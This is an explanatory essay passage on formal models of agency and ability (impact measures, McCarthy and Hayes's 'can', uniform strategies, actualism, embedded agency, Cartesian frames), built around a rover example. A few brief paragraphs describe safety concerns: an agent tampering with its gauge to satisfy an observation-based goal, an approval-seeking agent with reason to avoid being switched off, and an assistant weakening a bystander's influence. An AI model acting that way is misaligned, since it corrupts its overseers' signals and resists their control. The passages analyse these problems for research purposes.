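*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and others developed from relative reachability, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. It compares how well the agent could do on each function from the actual state and from the baseline. It penalises gains as well as losses, which discourages an agent from acquiring power but can also discourage sensible behaviour. If the auxiliary goals were to reach each of the twelve states, a rover at (1,1) that drove home instead of waiting would be penalised 7/12 for the seven states it kept within reach.

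*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises this approach by allowing any scoring function in place of the auxiliary values. It also adjusts the size of the penalty during operation instead of fixing it beforehand, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) observes that these measures apply mainly to simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the state, and advanced AI agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe completely. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the problem through evaluations. In one method, a language model imitates the agent's tools, so that dangerous actions show up without doing harm.

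Another limitation is that the measures protect the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about attainable utility preservation and a related method based on future tasks. People affected by an agent may care more about their own options, which can shrink while every state remains reachable. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes an assistant that weakens a bystander's influence in this way. The bystander's empowerment would fall, but reachability measures would not change.

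The operator who controls the rover's charger has 1 bit of empowerment when the rover is at (0,0) and tries to charge, because the operator decides whether it ends up in (0,3) or stays where it is. If a helpful program takes over the switch and keeps the charger on whenever the rover needs it, the rover can still reach every state it could reach before, but the operator's empowerment falls to zero.

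## What "can" means in such a model

Suppose the rover starts from (0,3) and runs a program that always waits at the dock, so it never moves. Its reachable set still contains eight states, and its empowerment over three steps is still 3 bits, because neither calculation includes the program. In this sense of "can", a machine can do things that it is certain not to do.

McCarthy and Hayes defined this sense of "can" in 1969. They wanted a program that decides what to do by comparing the results of the things it can do. Such a program has to list its alternatives in a way that is consistent with its being a deterministic machine.

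### Disconnecting the outputs

McCarthy and Hayes picture the world as a system of automata, simple machines that send signals to one another. Each automaton's next state depends on its present state and the signals it receives. If the system receives no signals from outside, the starting states determine everything that happens later.

An automaton can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on its output lines would eventually make the condition true. For this test, the lines are disconnected from the automaton so that an outsider can put any signals on them, while the other automata keep following their own rules.

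Their example has three automata, which all start in state 0:

- The first adds 1 to its state at every step. It sends the signal 2 while its state is 0, and 1 after that.
- The second adds to its state the first automaton's signal and twice the third's.
- The third stays at 0 if it is at 0, and otherwise adds 1. It sends 0 while its state is 0, and 1 otherwise.

| Step | First's state | First's signal | Third's signal | Second's state |
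|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The second automaton is never in state 1, but the first could put it there by sending 1 instead of 2 at the start. The third could not, because the first would still send 2 and no signal from the third can bring the total back down.

The modeller produces the rover's table by the same operation, disconnecting the program from the motor and the charger and listing what would follow from each command.

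McCarthy and Hayes argue that a machine that decides by reasoning should apply this sense of "can" to itself. It has not computed what it will do until it finishes reasoning, so if it counted only that action as possible, it would need the result of comparing its options before it could start comparing them. They think people reason in the same way. The cut also gives a meaning to sentences such as "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit", which a program needs to learn from its mistakes.

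A model may also leave a choice open because the modeller doesn't want to specify it. McCarthy's *Notes on Automata and Artificial Intelligence* (1975) gives the example of an airline customer who may reserve or cancel a seat at any time. A transition table looks the same whether its branches represent an agent's alternatives or details the modeller left out.

A drawback of the cut is that the resulting system can combine a state and a signal that never occur together in the original. In the example, when the outsider sends 1 at the start, the first automaton is in state 0, where its own rule always sends 2. McCarthy and Hayes discuss a human case. Someone asked how they would feel after challenging a man to a duel might reply that they can't imagine the state of mind in which they would do it. The answer would differ depending on whether the words came out as though somebody else controlled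 their voice or they had taken a drug that made them belligerent. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that an action that will not occur has a definite result only in a representation of the world, and they call this a blemish on their theory.

### Where to make the cut

What an agent can do also depends on where the modeller disconnects it. McCarthy and Hayes first disconnect a person at the joints, so that the outsider supplies the movements of the limbs. This choice works for asking whether someone can fit through a hole, but it also implies that the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would do it.

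If the modeller draws the boundary between the person and the environment at the nerves that lead to the muscles, the muscles' limits restrict what the person can do, and the person can no longer jump over the building. The person can still ride a unicycle, even without having learned, because the right nerve signals would keep it upright.

The third cut separates an imagined organ of will, which makes decisions, from the rest of the brain, which carries them out. Under this division, the person cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because the rest of the brain doesn't have the number. The person could dial it if somebody read out the digits.

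Even this cut doesn't explain "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". One could move the cut further inwards until a person can do only what they actually do, but then "can" would be superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes advise against looking for a single best sense of "can", because people use all of these senses, sometimes two in one sentence.

The rover's dead ends also depend on where the cut is made. A rover at (1,0) can drive home if the outsider turns the wheels directly, but not if the outsider only sends commands to the motor, because the motor has no power. If the outsider can choose only among the routines that the program already has, a rover without a charging routine cannot charge, even at the dock.

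For a computer program, McCarthy and Hayes list three senses of being able to achieve a goal:

- Some subprogram that would achieve the goal exists and would fit in memory, whether or not the program knows of it.
- Such a subprogram exists, and the information in memory implies that it would work, by a proof that the program could check.
- The program's usual problem-solving method would find the subprogram if the program adopted the goal.

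A password-guessing program shows how the first sense differs from the others. Because a subprogram that types the right password exists, the program can log in under the first sense, but not under the second if nothing in its memory indicates the password.

McCarthy and Hayes give two definitions of "can" for systems that also receive signals from outside. Under the first, *can_a*, a single sequence of outputs must achieve the goal whatever the outside signals are. Under the second, *can_b*, the outputs may depend on the signals the automaton receives, which changes the order of the quantifiers. An automaton can then achieve a goal if some automaton put in its place would achieve it.

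Suppose the dock has two sockets, an outside switch decides which one is live, and a lamp shows the rover which one it is. The rover has one attempt to plug in. It cannot charge in the first sense, because either socket might be dead, but it can in the second, because a machine in its place could read the lamp. This holds even if the rover's own program ignores the lamp. If the lamp's signal never reaches the rover, the rover cannot charge in either sense.

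McCarthy and Hayes do not know which of the two definitions is better. Both make an automaton's ability depend on its place in the system and not on what is inside it, which they admit is somewhat counter-intuitive. Moving the cut inwards makes this less odd, because more of the person's characteristics then lie outside the part that the outsider replaces.

If what an agent can do depends on how we divide up the world, is any division correct? McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees a collection of people. The other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. The first Martian can argue that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads. When the meeting ends, the heads stop interacting with each other but keep interacting with their bodies.

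The formal version starts with an automaton that has k states and no inputs. Its states fill the cells of a grid, one per cell. Each state's row gives the state of one part of the automaton, and its column gives the state of the other. Every way of filling the grid divides the automaton in two. Twelve states can fill a 3 × 4 grid in 12! = 479,001,600 ways.

A division is good when little information needs to pass between the parts. The rover's division into position and charge is good in this sense. Once the command is fixed, the only fact about the charge that affects the position is whether it is zero, and the only fact about the position that affects the charge is whether the rover is at the dock. McCarthy and Hayes argue by counting that few automata have any division with so few signals, so an automaton that has one is very unlikely to have a second that is really different. They conclude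 that the usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has a "unique, objective and usually preferred status", and that the corresponding sense of "can" has it too.

They do not work out the count, in which all automata with k states are equally likely. The world is not a typical automaton. Cells form organs, organs form people and people form companies, and at each level the parts interact more closely inside a unit than across its edge. Several divisions can therefore pass the Martian's test. The argument is a convincing reason not to lump all the heads together, but it is no help in choosing between the joints, the nerves and the will, which all lie within one person. Later formalisms such as Cartesian frames, which pair an agent's possible choices with those of its environment, allow many divisions of the same world.

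### Having a winning action without knowing which

The person who doesn't know the secret number has a winning action but can't tell which one it is. The original form of alternating-time temporal logic does not capture this problem, because it allows a strategy to depend on facts that the agent cannot observe. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate the problem in *Constructive Knowledge* with a robber and a safe. In the simplest version, a banker sets the code to 0 or 1 and walks away. The robber did not see the code and has one attempt to open the safe.

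| | The code is 0 | The code is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| type 0 | the safe opens | the vault locks the robber in |
| type 1 | the vault locks the robber in | the safe opens |

The rule "type 0 if the code is 0, and type 1 if it is 1" always opens the safe, so the original logic counts the robber as able to open it. But the robber can't follow this rule. A *uniform* strategy avoids the problem by prescribing the same action in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) writes the condition as

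if q ~ q′, then s(q) = s(q′),

where q ~ q′ means that the agent cannot distinguish q from q′, and s(q) is the action that the strategy picks in q.

Uniformity alone is not enough. Suppose the banker has set the safe's five-digit code to 23087 and left. The strategy "type 23087 whatever happens" is uniform, and it opens the safe. The robber knows that a strategy of this kind exists, since some code must work, but doesn't know which one it is.

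Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore require one strategy that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. Philosophers distinguish knowledge *de dicto*, which is knowing that some strategy works, from knowledge *de re*, which is knowing of a particular strategy that it works. The robber has only *de dicto* knowledge. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) similarly separates *weak* uniformity, where a uniform strategy has to work only from the actual state, from *strong* uniformity, where it has to work from every state that some member of the group cannot distinguish from the actual one.

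The rover can face the same problem. Suppose it is at position 1 with one or two units of charge and doesn't know which. Its engineers want the battery to be empty when it gets home, so they can test the charger. From (1,1) it has to move in at once, because waiting would strand it. From (1,2) it has to wait one step first, because otherwise it would get home with a unit left. It has a winning plan in each state, but no single plan wins in both.

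Sometimes the agent can find out what it needs to know. McCarthy and Hayes give the example of looking up someone's number in the phone book and then calling them. To prove this works, they have to assume that the caller still has the telephone after opening the book, and that the other person is still at home. With n actions and m changeable facts, one might need mn such statements about what stays the same. McCarthy and Hayes named this the *frame problem*.

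A group can have or lack the necessary knowledge in more ways than a single agent can. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that a gang of robbers who can talk beforehand may combine what they know to find a winning plan. If they can't communicate, each must identify the same plan and know that the others have identified it too. A company may be able to carry out a plan that only its consultants could work out. Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore let the modeller specify whose knowledge counts and who has to act.

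Remembering past observations helps an agent, but it makes such abilities much harder to check. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* cites a proof that no algorithm can decide every case for more than three agents with perfect memory and imperfect information. The paper shows that the question becomes decidable in a logic where the agents use up a resource as they act.

### One's own later choices

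The most disputed part of a model may be the agent's own future. *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, made famous a case that Holly Goldman, now Holly Smith, had introduced in 1978. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) has three possible outcomes. The values in the table are only for illustration.

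| What the professor does | Result for the student | Value |
|---|---|---|
| accepts and writes the review | a first-rate job offer | 10 |
| declines | a second-rate job offer, with someone else's help | 5 |
| accepts and doesn't write it | no job offer | 0 |

The professor is able to write the review, but after accepting would freely choose not to. Should the professor accept?

*Possibilists* say the professor should accept, because accepting is part of the best series of actions open to him. In a state-transition model, they treat writing as a later choice, so accepting is worth the larger of 10 and 0. *Actualists* judge accepting by what would actually follow, so they say he should not accept. They build his not writing into the transition rule, which makes accepting worth 0.

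The viability kernel reflects the possibilist view. It includes (1,2) because the rover could still move in from there, whether or not it would. Suppose the rover's program always drives it further out from that point. A launch is then certain to strand the rover from the standpoint of a launch controller who decides only whether it leaves the dock, but not from that of an engineer who can rewrite the program. The professor's case is harder because the same person is in both positions.

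A good argument for actualism is that possibilist advice can lead to disaster. However terrible the outcome of accepting and not writing, possibilists would still say that the professor ought to accept. A friend who knew the professor well would surely advise declining. Actualism also fits ordinary prudence. In an example from Christopher Woodard, Smith is afraid of flying and would not board the plane after buying a ticket. Buying one seems a waste of money, even though Smith could board.

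Possibilists reply that giving advice is itself an action with consequences. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell them to do. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, one should say "turn left", but the child still ought to turn right. Possibilists can also say that the professor has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline given that it won't get written.

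The best argument for possibilism is that actualism seems to let people off too easily. Under actualism, the professor escapes a duty by being disposed to neglect it, even though nothing prevents the professor from writing. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a related worry, that people who treat their own future choices as given facts are in some sense denying responsibility for them. The worry would not arise if the predicted behaviour were compulsive or unintentional, but the professor refuses freely.

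Simple versions of actualism also imply conflicting obligations. Declining is better than accepting by 5 to 0, but accepting and writing is better than declining by 10 to 5. The professor therefore ought to decline, and also ought to accept and write. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that the professor can still do everything required. If the professor did accept and write, accepting would not lead to not writing, so there would be no duty to decline.

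*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* objects that this reply fails when the later refusal is only very likely. If there is a 1% chance that the professor would write the review, accepting has an expected value of 0.1, so the professor ought to decline. Even if the professor accepted and then wrote the review, the chance beforehand would still have been 1%. The post concludes that people have reasons for single acts and not for sequences of acts, so the only duty is to decline.

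Both sides may agree on everything the professor can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about which abilities matter morally. It describes two senses of ability that Goldman distinguished. In the first, an agent can perform a sequence of actions if each step will be within their power once they have taken the earlier ones. In the second, an agent can do something later if wanting now to do it later would lead them to do it. The professor can accept and write in the first sense, but not in the second if no resolution made now would last. Goldman came to prefer the second sense because people can't make practical use of advice to do what they can't now ensure.

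Portmore's *What Are Our Options?* similarly limits an agent's options to what the agent can secure at the time. Whether "accept and write" belongs in A(s) then depends on whether the professor would carry out a decision made today. This partly answers the complaint about excuses, since a professor who carries out resolutions can't use a habit of laziness as an excuse. *Probabilism* uses probabilities in place of the fact about what the agent would do, so the later choice becomes part of a transition kernel. With the values above, accepting has the higher expected value if the chance of writing is more than one half.

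### Are all options decisions?

Theories of choice usually start from a given set of options. *Options as mentalia* (2026) notes that philosophers have written little about what makes something an option. Hedden (2012) proposes in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that an agent's only options are the decisions the agent can make now.

Hedden's example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to wade across, and that would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back 0 and being swept away −100, and that she gives herself an 80% chance. If "cross the creek" is an option, and the description includes reaching the other side, its expected value is 10. The calculation leaves out the chance of drowning, because nobody who gets across drowns. Deciding to try is worth

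0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12,

so she should turn back.

Hedden also imagines a double of Jane who has the same beliefs and desires but is in fact unable to cross. It would be odd to criticise only one of them for turning back. Hedden therefore requires that an agent be able to take each option, believe that she is able to, and have the same options as anyone with the same beliefs and desires. Decisions seem to meet all three conditions, because the decisions people can make appear to depend only on their minds.

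This also implies that a professor who expects not to write should decline. Hedden adopts Michael Bratman's view that people cannot decide to do something they believe they won't do. A puzzle by Gregory Kavka supports this view. Someone offers you a large sum if you decide now to drink a mild poison in an hour, and will pay even if you later refuse. If you expect to refuse, it seems that you can't make the decision. Similarly, the professor can't decide to accept and write, so the best remaining decision is to decline. Hedden adds that the professor may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed, or for lacking good evidence when expecting not to write.

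In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) replies that Hedden's first and third conditions together leave nobody with any options. Any person, at any moment, could have a double with the same mind who is about to be killed by lightning. The double has no time to do anything, even make a decision, and so has no options. If people with the same minds must have the same options, then nobody has any. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the world outside the mind. The rover's table fits this conclusion, because "in" is admissible at (1,1) but not at (1,0), even if a faulty gauge gives the program the same reading in both states.

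Hedden could make the weaker claim that people are rarely wrong about which decisions they can make. Koon answers that they are just as rarely wrong about which simple bodily movements they can make. In Koon's own account, an option specifies what each muscle and mental faculty under the agent's control will do over a short interval. This makes the options mutually exclusive and gives only one way to list them, so the professor's conflicting instructions cannot arise. The list is enormous, though. A hundred muscles with only two settings each would give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

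An older definition also has trouble with how finely to divide options. David Lewis took an agent's options to be the most specific propositions that the agent can make true at will. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, objects that anyone who can raise a hand can also make it true that they raise a hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. That proposition is more specific, so raising a hand would not count as an option. The follow-up post *What are our options? (again)* still defends Lewis against Hedden, who attributed to him a cruder definition that the creek example refutes.

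Hedden and Koon in effect divide the person at different places. Hedden's options are decisions, which correspond to the organ of will, while Koon's are movements, which lie close to the nerves. Koon's options therefore have the unicycle problem. At every moment, a beginner is able to make the small movement that would keep the unicycle upright, so some sequence of available options amounts to riding it, but the beginner still falls off, for the same reason that the robber can't open the safe.

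## Drawing the line between agent and environment

The rover's table describes its position and battery, but not the program that picks its actions. The modeller has placed the program outside the world and connected the two by fixed channels, one carrying commands to the world and the other carrying readings of position and charge back to the program. For every state, the table also gives the result of each admissible action, including actions the program will never pick.

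*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares an agent of this kind to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can change his brain. The paper calls such agents *dualistic*. Its main example from theory is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so AIXI is not part of any environment it considers.

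### Agents inside the world

Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she acts on. This changes her situation in four ways:

- **She has no clear channels.** The world may contain a copy of Emmy that runs the same code. If both copies always act alike, it is unclear whether her output is one robot's movement or two.
- **She is smaller than the world.** A memory of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ situations, and the world contains that memory and everything else. Emmy therefore can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of complete hypotheses and rules out the false ones, but none of the hypotheses she can store is true in every detail.
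- **She can change herself.** Emmy may improve her own reasoning, and she needs some assurance that her goals will survive the improvement.
- **She consists of ordinary parts.** Some of those parts may start to pursue aims of their own. If she sets up a subsystem only to make money, it may propose plans that make money and ruin everything else she wants.

The world can also change Emmy. Heat might corrupt the rover's program while its position and charge stay the same. The table can't represent this, because the program is not part of the state.

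Choice also becomes puzzling, because Emmy's action is one more fact about the world and she will take only one action. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and that of its world. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "If I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", with x greater than y. It takes the five if it finds such a proof and the ten otherwise.

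One would expect the search to fail. Given enough time, however, the agent finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, and takes the five. Call this statement P. The argument runs as follows:

1. If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true, and the agent does not take the ten.
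3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this much from the source code.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. So P has a proof.

More thought does not help the agent, because P really is true.

This problem arises when an agent must work out the results of its actions from a description of a world that includes the agent itself. A chess program doesn't have it, because the rules that give the result of each move don't mention the program. The same is true of the rover's table, because McCarthy and Hayes separate the program from its outputs.

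### Describing both sides of the boundary

The most modest response keeps the boundary and adds a description of what is on the agent's side. A *Cartesian world model* is a 7-tuple

(E, O, I, A, observe, orient, execute),

where E is the set of environment states, O the observations, I the agent's internal states and A the actions. With a fourth map, *decide*, the system takes one step like this:

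1. decide(i) gives an action a.
2. execute(e, a) gives the next environment state e′.
3. observe(e′, a) gives an observation o.
4. orient(o, i) gives the next internal state i′.

The last three steps may involve chance. The tuple leaves out *decide* because that is the part the agent has to settle.

For a rover with an unreliable gauge, E is the set of twelve states and *execute* is the transition table. O contains the gauge readings, I contains the program's possible estimates of the charge, and *orient* revises the estimate after each reading. A POMDP solver would need infinitely many internal states to store every possible belief exactly, but a Cartesian world model can use just a few.

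The added detail lets one say what a goal is about. One rover might want a full battery, which is a fact about E, and another might want its gauge to read 3, which is a fact about O. Only the second has a reason to tamper with the gauge. Behaviour often doesn't reveal which kind of goal an agent has. For example, a thermostat's observations correspond one to one with its internal states, so one can equally well describe it as seeking a certain reading or a certain internal state.

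The framework's designers list three problems with it. The most basic is that the boundary between the agent and its environment is part of the description, not the world, and an agent might discover this. The discovery need not stop it from acting, since people kept acting after they learned that they are made of atoms. But an agent designed to care only about its own way of deciding might come to regard itself as the whole universe, and would then care about everything. It might also start to count becoming a different kind of agent as one of its possible actions.

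Another problem is that an agent seeking as much approval as possible over its lifetime has a reason to avoid being switched off, wherever the boundary between agent and environment lies. Safe agents may therefore have to care only about the present episode, and nobody understands that property well enough to say whether it would be sufficient. The remaining problem is that a supervisor who rewards actions that earn approval may train the agent to value either those actions or situations in which people approve of it.

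### A matrix of choices

Cartesian frames drop the channels and the steps. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple

C = (A, E, ·),

where A is the set of ways the agent could be, E is the set of ways the environment could be, and a · e is the world that results from a and e together. One can write a finite frame as a matrix with a row for each a and a column for each e. The same worlds allow many frames, so the boundary becomes something a modeller lays over the world and can move.

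For example, suppose a rover is at the dock with an empty battery, and an operator controls the charger. The following frame covers a single step and records only the battery.

| | charger on | charger off |
|---|---|---|
| charge | full | empty |
| wait | empty | empty |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines what an agent can do by examining the rows. Let S be a set of worlds, such as those where the battery is full.

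- The agent can *ensure* S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can *prevent* S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It can *control* S if it can do both.

The rover can ensure an empty battery by waiting, which also prevents a full one. It can't ensure a full battery, so it controls nothing. If each world also specifies which command the rover sent, the rover controls the command. What an agent controls therefore depends on how finely the modeller describes the worlds.

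Exchanging rows and columns turns the environment into the agent. Here that gives the operator's frame, which has the same entries. The mathematics doesn't require the rows to belong to anything that makes decisions. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter deliberately uses the atmosphere as the agent. Its two options are to trap sunlight or not, and the environment's are melting or frozen ice sheets.

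The two-by-two matrix has no probabilities, so a charger that is on 99% of the time looks the same as one that is on 1% of the time. It also doesn't show whether the operator sets the switch before or after the rover acts, or include the next step, when the rover could try again. A modeller can include later steps, though not probabilities, by making each row a whole policy and each world a whole history. The standard rover, starting from (0,3) with no operator, then has one column and 11,664 rows, one for each of its deterministic memoryless policies. Those policies produce only ten histories, so most rows are duplicates.

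Garrabrant and colleagues treat two frames as equivalent if deleting all duplicate rows and columns makes them match. The deletion reduces the rover's 11,664 rows to ten and removes the double counting of "wait" and "charge" at (0,3). But the reduced frame is much less useful for studying admissible actions, because it no longer has a separate list A(s) for each state and leaves out states that the rover cannot reach.

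### Comparing agents

A *morphism* relates one frame to another. From C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆), it consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F back to E such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. In other words, g translates each choice of the first agent into a choice of the second, h translates each environment of the second into one of the first, and both routes lead to the same world.

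Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who scores her possible journeys. She knows about the seaside road and the highway, and then discovers a country road.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

There is a morphism from the frame with two roads to the frame with three, because each old road and each kind of weather has an exact counterpart. No morphism goes the other way, because no entry in the smaller frame equals 6. Whenever a morphism exists, the second agent can ensure everything that the first can, because g turns a row inside S into another row inside S. The driver's discovery raises the score she can ensure from 5 to 6.

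A frame can also contain smaller agents. A frame C is a *subagent* of a frame D if C's agent can be seen as playing a game whose outcomes are D's options, as a player's moves help to determine what the team does. The two basic ways to make a subagent are *committing*, which deletes some of the agent's rows, and *externalising*, which moves part of its decision to the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent can be made by committing the larger agent to some of its options and then externalising part of what remains.

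Shah illustrates both with Alice, who either cooks or eats out. Suppose she knows two recipes and three restaurants, which gives her five options. If she commits to eating out, she has three. If one externalises the choice between cooking and eating out, the remaining agent must choose a recipe in case she cooks and a restaurant in case she eats out, so it has 2 × 3 = 6 options. It has more options than Alice but less control, because something else now decides whether she cooks.

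Putting the parts back together is harder. In another of Shah's examples, a button counts as pressed if either Alice or Bob presses it. As a team, they have full control over the button, but in each of their individual frames the environment may also press it. You can't tell from these two frames alone whether a third person, Charlie, can press it too. Recording who pressed the button would resolve this. The two-by-two frame for the charger has the same gap, since its "charger off" column might include a second operator with another switch.

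### What an agent can observe, and when

A frame also defines observation in terms of the agent's choices. An agent can *observe* S if, for any two rows a and b, it has a row that matches a in worlds inside S and b in worlds outside S. Suppose a lamp shows the rover whether the charger is on, and the worlds record both the command and the switch. The rover can now observe the switch, because it has four rows: always charge, always wait, charge only if the charger is on, and charge only if it is off. If the worlds record only the battery, the two new rows duplicate the old ones, so the lamp's information can't help the rover fill the battery. Deleting the duplicates gives back the two-by-two matrix.

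An agent can't observe what it controls. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves this with an argument that resembles the liar paradox. Suppose that in some column, row a leads to a world inside S and row b to a world outside it. If the agent could observe S, it would have a row that matches b whenever the resulting world is in S and matches a whenever it isn't. In this column, that row would lead outside S if it led inside, and vice versa, so it can't exist. So if S is observable, every column must lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it, and the agent has no control over S.

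An agent with only one row counts as observing everything, because every conditional policy amounts to choosing that row. An agent that can pick any world observes nothing that could turn out either way. This is an odd use of "observe", since the standard rover knows its position and charge perfectly. In its one-column frame, however, both result from its own policy, and it has no outside facts to respond to.

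The definitions can also handle an agent that might never exist. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds a column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born. The agent can no longer ensure that it carries an umbrella, so it controls nothing. It can still ensure that it carries one if there is no meteor.

Garrabrant's *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020) derives a notion of time from the same framework. In its example, Yosef chooses the first digit of a binary number, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Yosef has two choices for the first digit and four ways to make the third depend on the second, which gives the frame eight rows. Zoe has four ways to make the second digit depend on the first, which gives it four columns.

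Yosef can't observe the second digit in this frame, because his policy also fixes the first digit, which comes too early to depend on the second. If we externalise the first digit, the environment determines the first two digits, in four possible combinations, and Yosef has 2⁴ = 16 ways to make the third depend on them. He can then observe the second digit. "Observable after a certain time" therefore means observable once everything up to that time counts as part of the environment. Garrabrant proves that as more of the history moves into the environment, an agent's control can only shrink and the set of things it can observe can only grow.

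Cartesian frames thus answer part of the embedded agency objection. The boundary can move, one agent can lie inside another, and inputs, outputs and time can be derived from the matrix. Frames do not explain choice, because they take the rows, which are the agent's options, as given. The agent with the two bills has two rows, one worth 5 and one worth 10. Shah points out that one can't apply a frame directly to deterministic physical laws, and that the theory offers no method for finding the agents inside a neural network. Garrabrant lists connecting frames with *logical uncertainty* as a major open problem. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as the output of one's own code. The set W contains worlds that never come about, and an agent that reasons about its own code may be able to prove that some of them are impossible.

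### Trajectories without inputs or outputs

The control theorist Jan Willems removed the boundary in work that began in the 1980s by describing systems without inputs or outputs. In his *behavioural approach*, a system consists of a set of times, a set of values that its variables can take, and the set of trajectories that its laws allow, which he called the system's *behaviour*.

Willems derived inputs from the behaviour because physical laws seldom distinguish causes from effects. In a resistor, the voltage equals the current times the resistance. An engineer can fix the voltage and let the current follow, or fix the current and let the voltage follow, and the same law holds. For Willems, a variable can serve as an input if it is free, meaning that any signal in that variable fits some trajectory the laws allow. In the resistor, either the voltage or the current can be the input.

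Connecting two systems means requiring them to agree on the variables they share, which leaves only the trajectories that both allow. A program for the rover restricts its trajectories in the same way. For example, a program that always waits leaves a rover at (0,3) with only the trajectory that stays there.

Even controllability can be defined without inputs. For systems whose laws do not change with time, Willems called a behaviour controllable if the past of any allowed trajectory can be joined to the future of any other, after some delay. The rover's behaviour is not controllable in this sense, because no allowed trajectory joins a past that ends at (1,0) to a future of round trips.

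This description loses the difference between what can happen and what someone can bring about. Suppose the variables are position and charge, and a rover is at the dock with an empty battery. It has the same two possible next states, full or still empty, whether an operator controls the charger, the rover alone controls it, or the operator decides everything. Unlike the set of trajectories, the two-by-two matrix distinguishes these cases. To ask what the rover can ensure, one has to divide the variables again into those the rover sets and those something else sets.

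### Agency relative to a frame

If the modeller chooses the boundary, whether something is an agent at all may depend on that choice. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that it does. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether something meets each condition requires a further decision.

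When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick may count as part of the agent or as part of the environment. Similarly, when a learning program is built on a neural network, the agent may include the whole network or only its last few layers, with the rest belonging to the environment. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Jiang that the optimal policy can depend on this choice.

A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of an action, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. Formal tests for this difference start from a list of causal variables, and the same system can pass or fail depending on which variables are listed.

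Any behaviour fits some goal. One can describe a broken thermostat stuck at 20° as having the goal of staying at 20°, or a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Deciding which goals are meaningful therefore requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

A rover with a memoryless policy adapts to its situation in the sense that it acts differently at (1,1) and (1,2), but not in the sense of changing how it responds to a given state.

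Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later. They make a good case that these decisions must come before measuring agency. Their stronger claim, that the decisions are arbitrary, doesn't follow, because some choices predict better than others. The hypothesis that a working thermostat aims at 20° correctly predicts that it will turn on the heating when someone opens a window in winter, while the hypothesis that a rock aims to be a rock predicts nothing new. McCarthy and Hayes rank boundaries in another way, by looking for the division with the fewest signals. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, but they consider the choice of principle an open question.

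The usual formal definitions offer little help in deciding where an agent ends and its environment begins. In their paper on plasticity, Abel and colleagues define the two so symmetrically that swapping the sets of actions and observations turns an agent into an environment, and vice versa.

The same paper speculates that a system is an agent exactly when its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. But the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa, so an environment passes this test whenever its agent does. If the rover's policy responds to whether its wheels grip, the sand would count as an agent too. Excluding the sand requires a condition that treats agent and environment differently, such as having a goal.

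### Memory on the other side of the boundary

Wherever the boundary lies, an agent may keep some of its memory in the environment. For example, the rover that had to make one trip and then stay at the dock forever needed one extra bit of memory, but that bit doesn't have to be in the rover. If its wheels leave tracks that it can see from the dock, it can follow the rule "leave if there are no tracks, otherwise wait". The model still needs 24 states, but the rover's program needs no memory.

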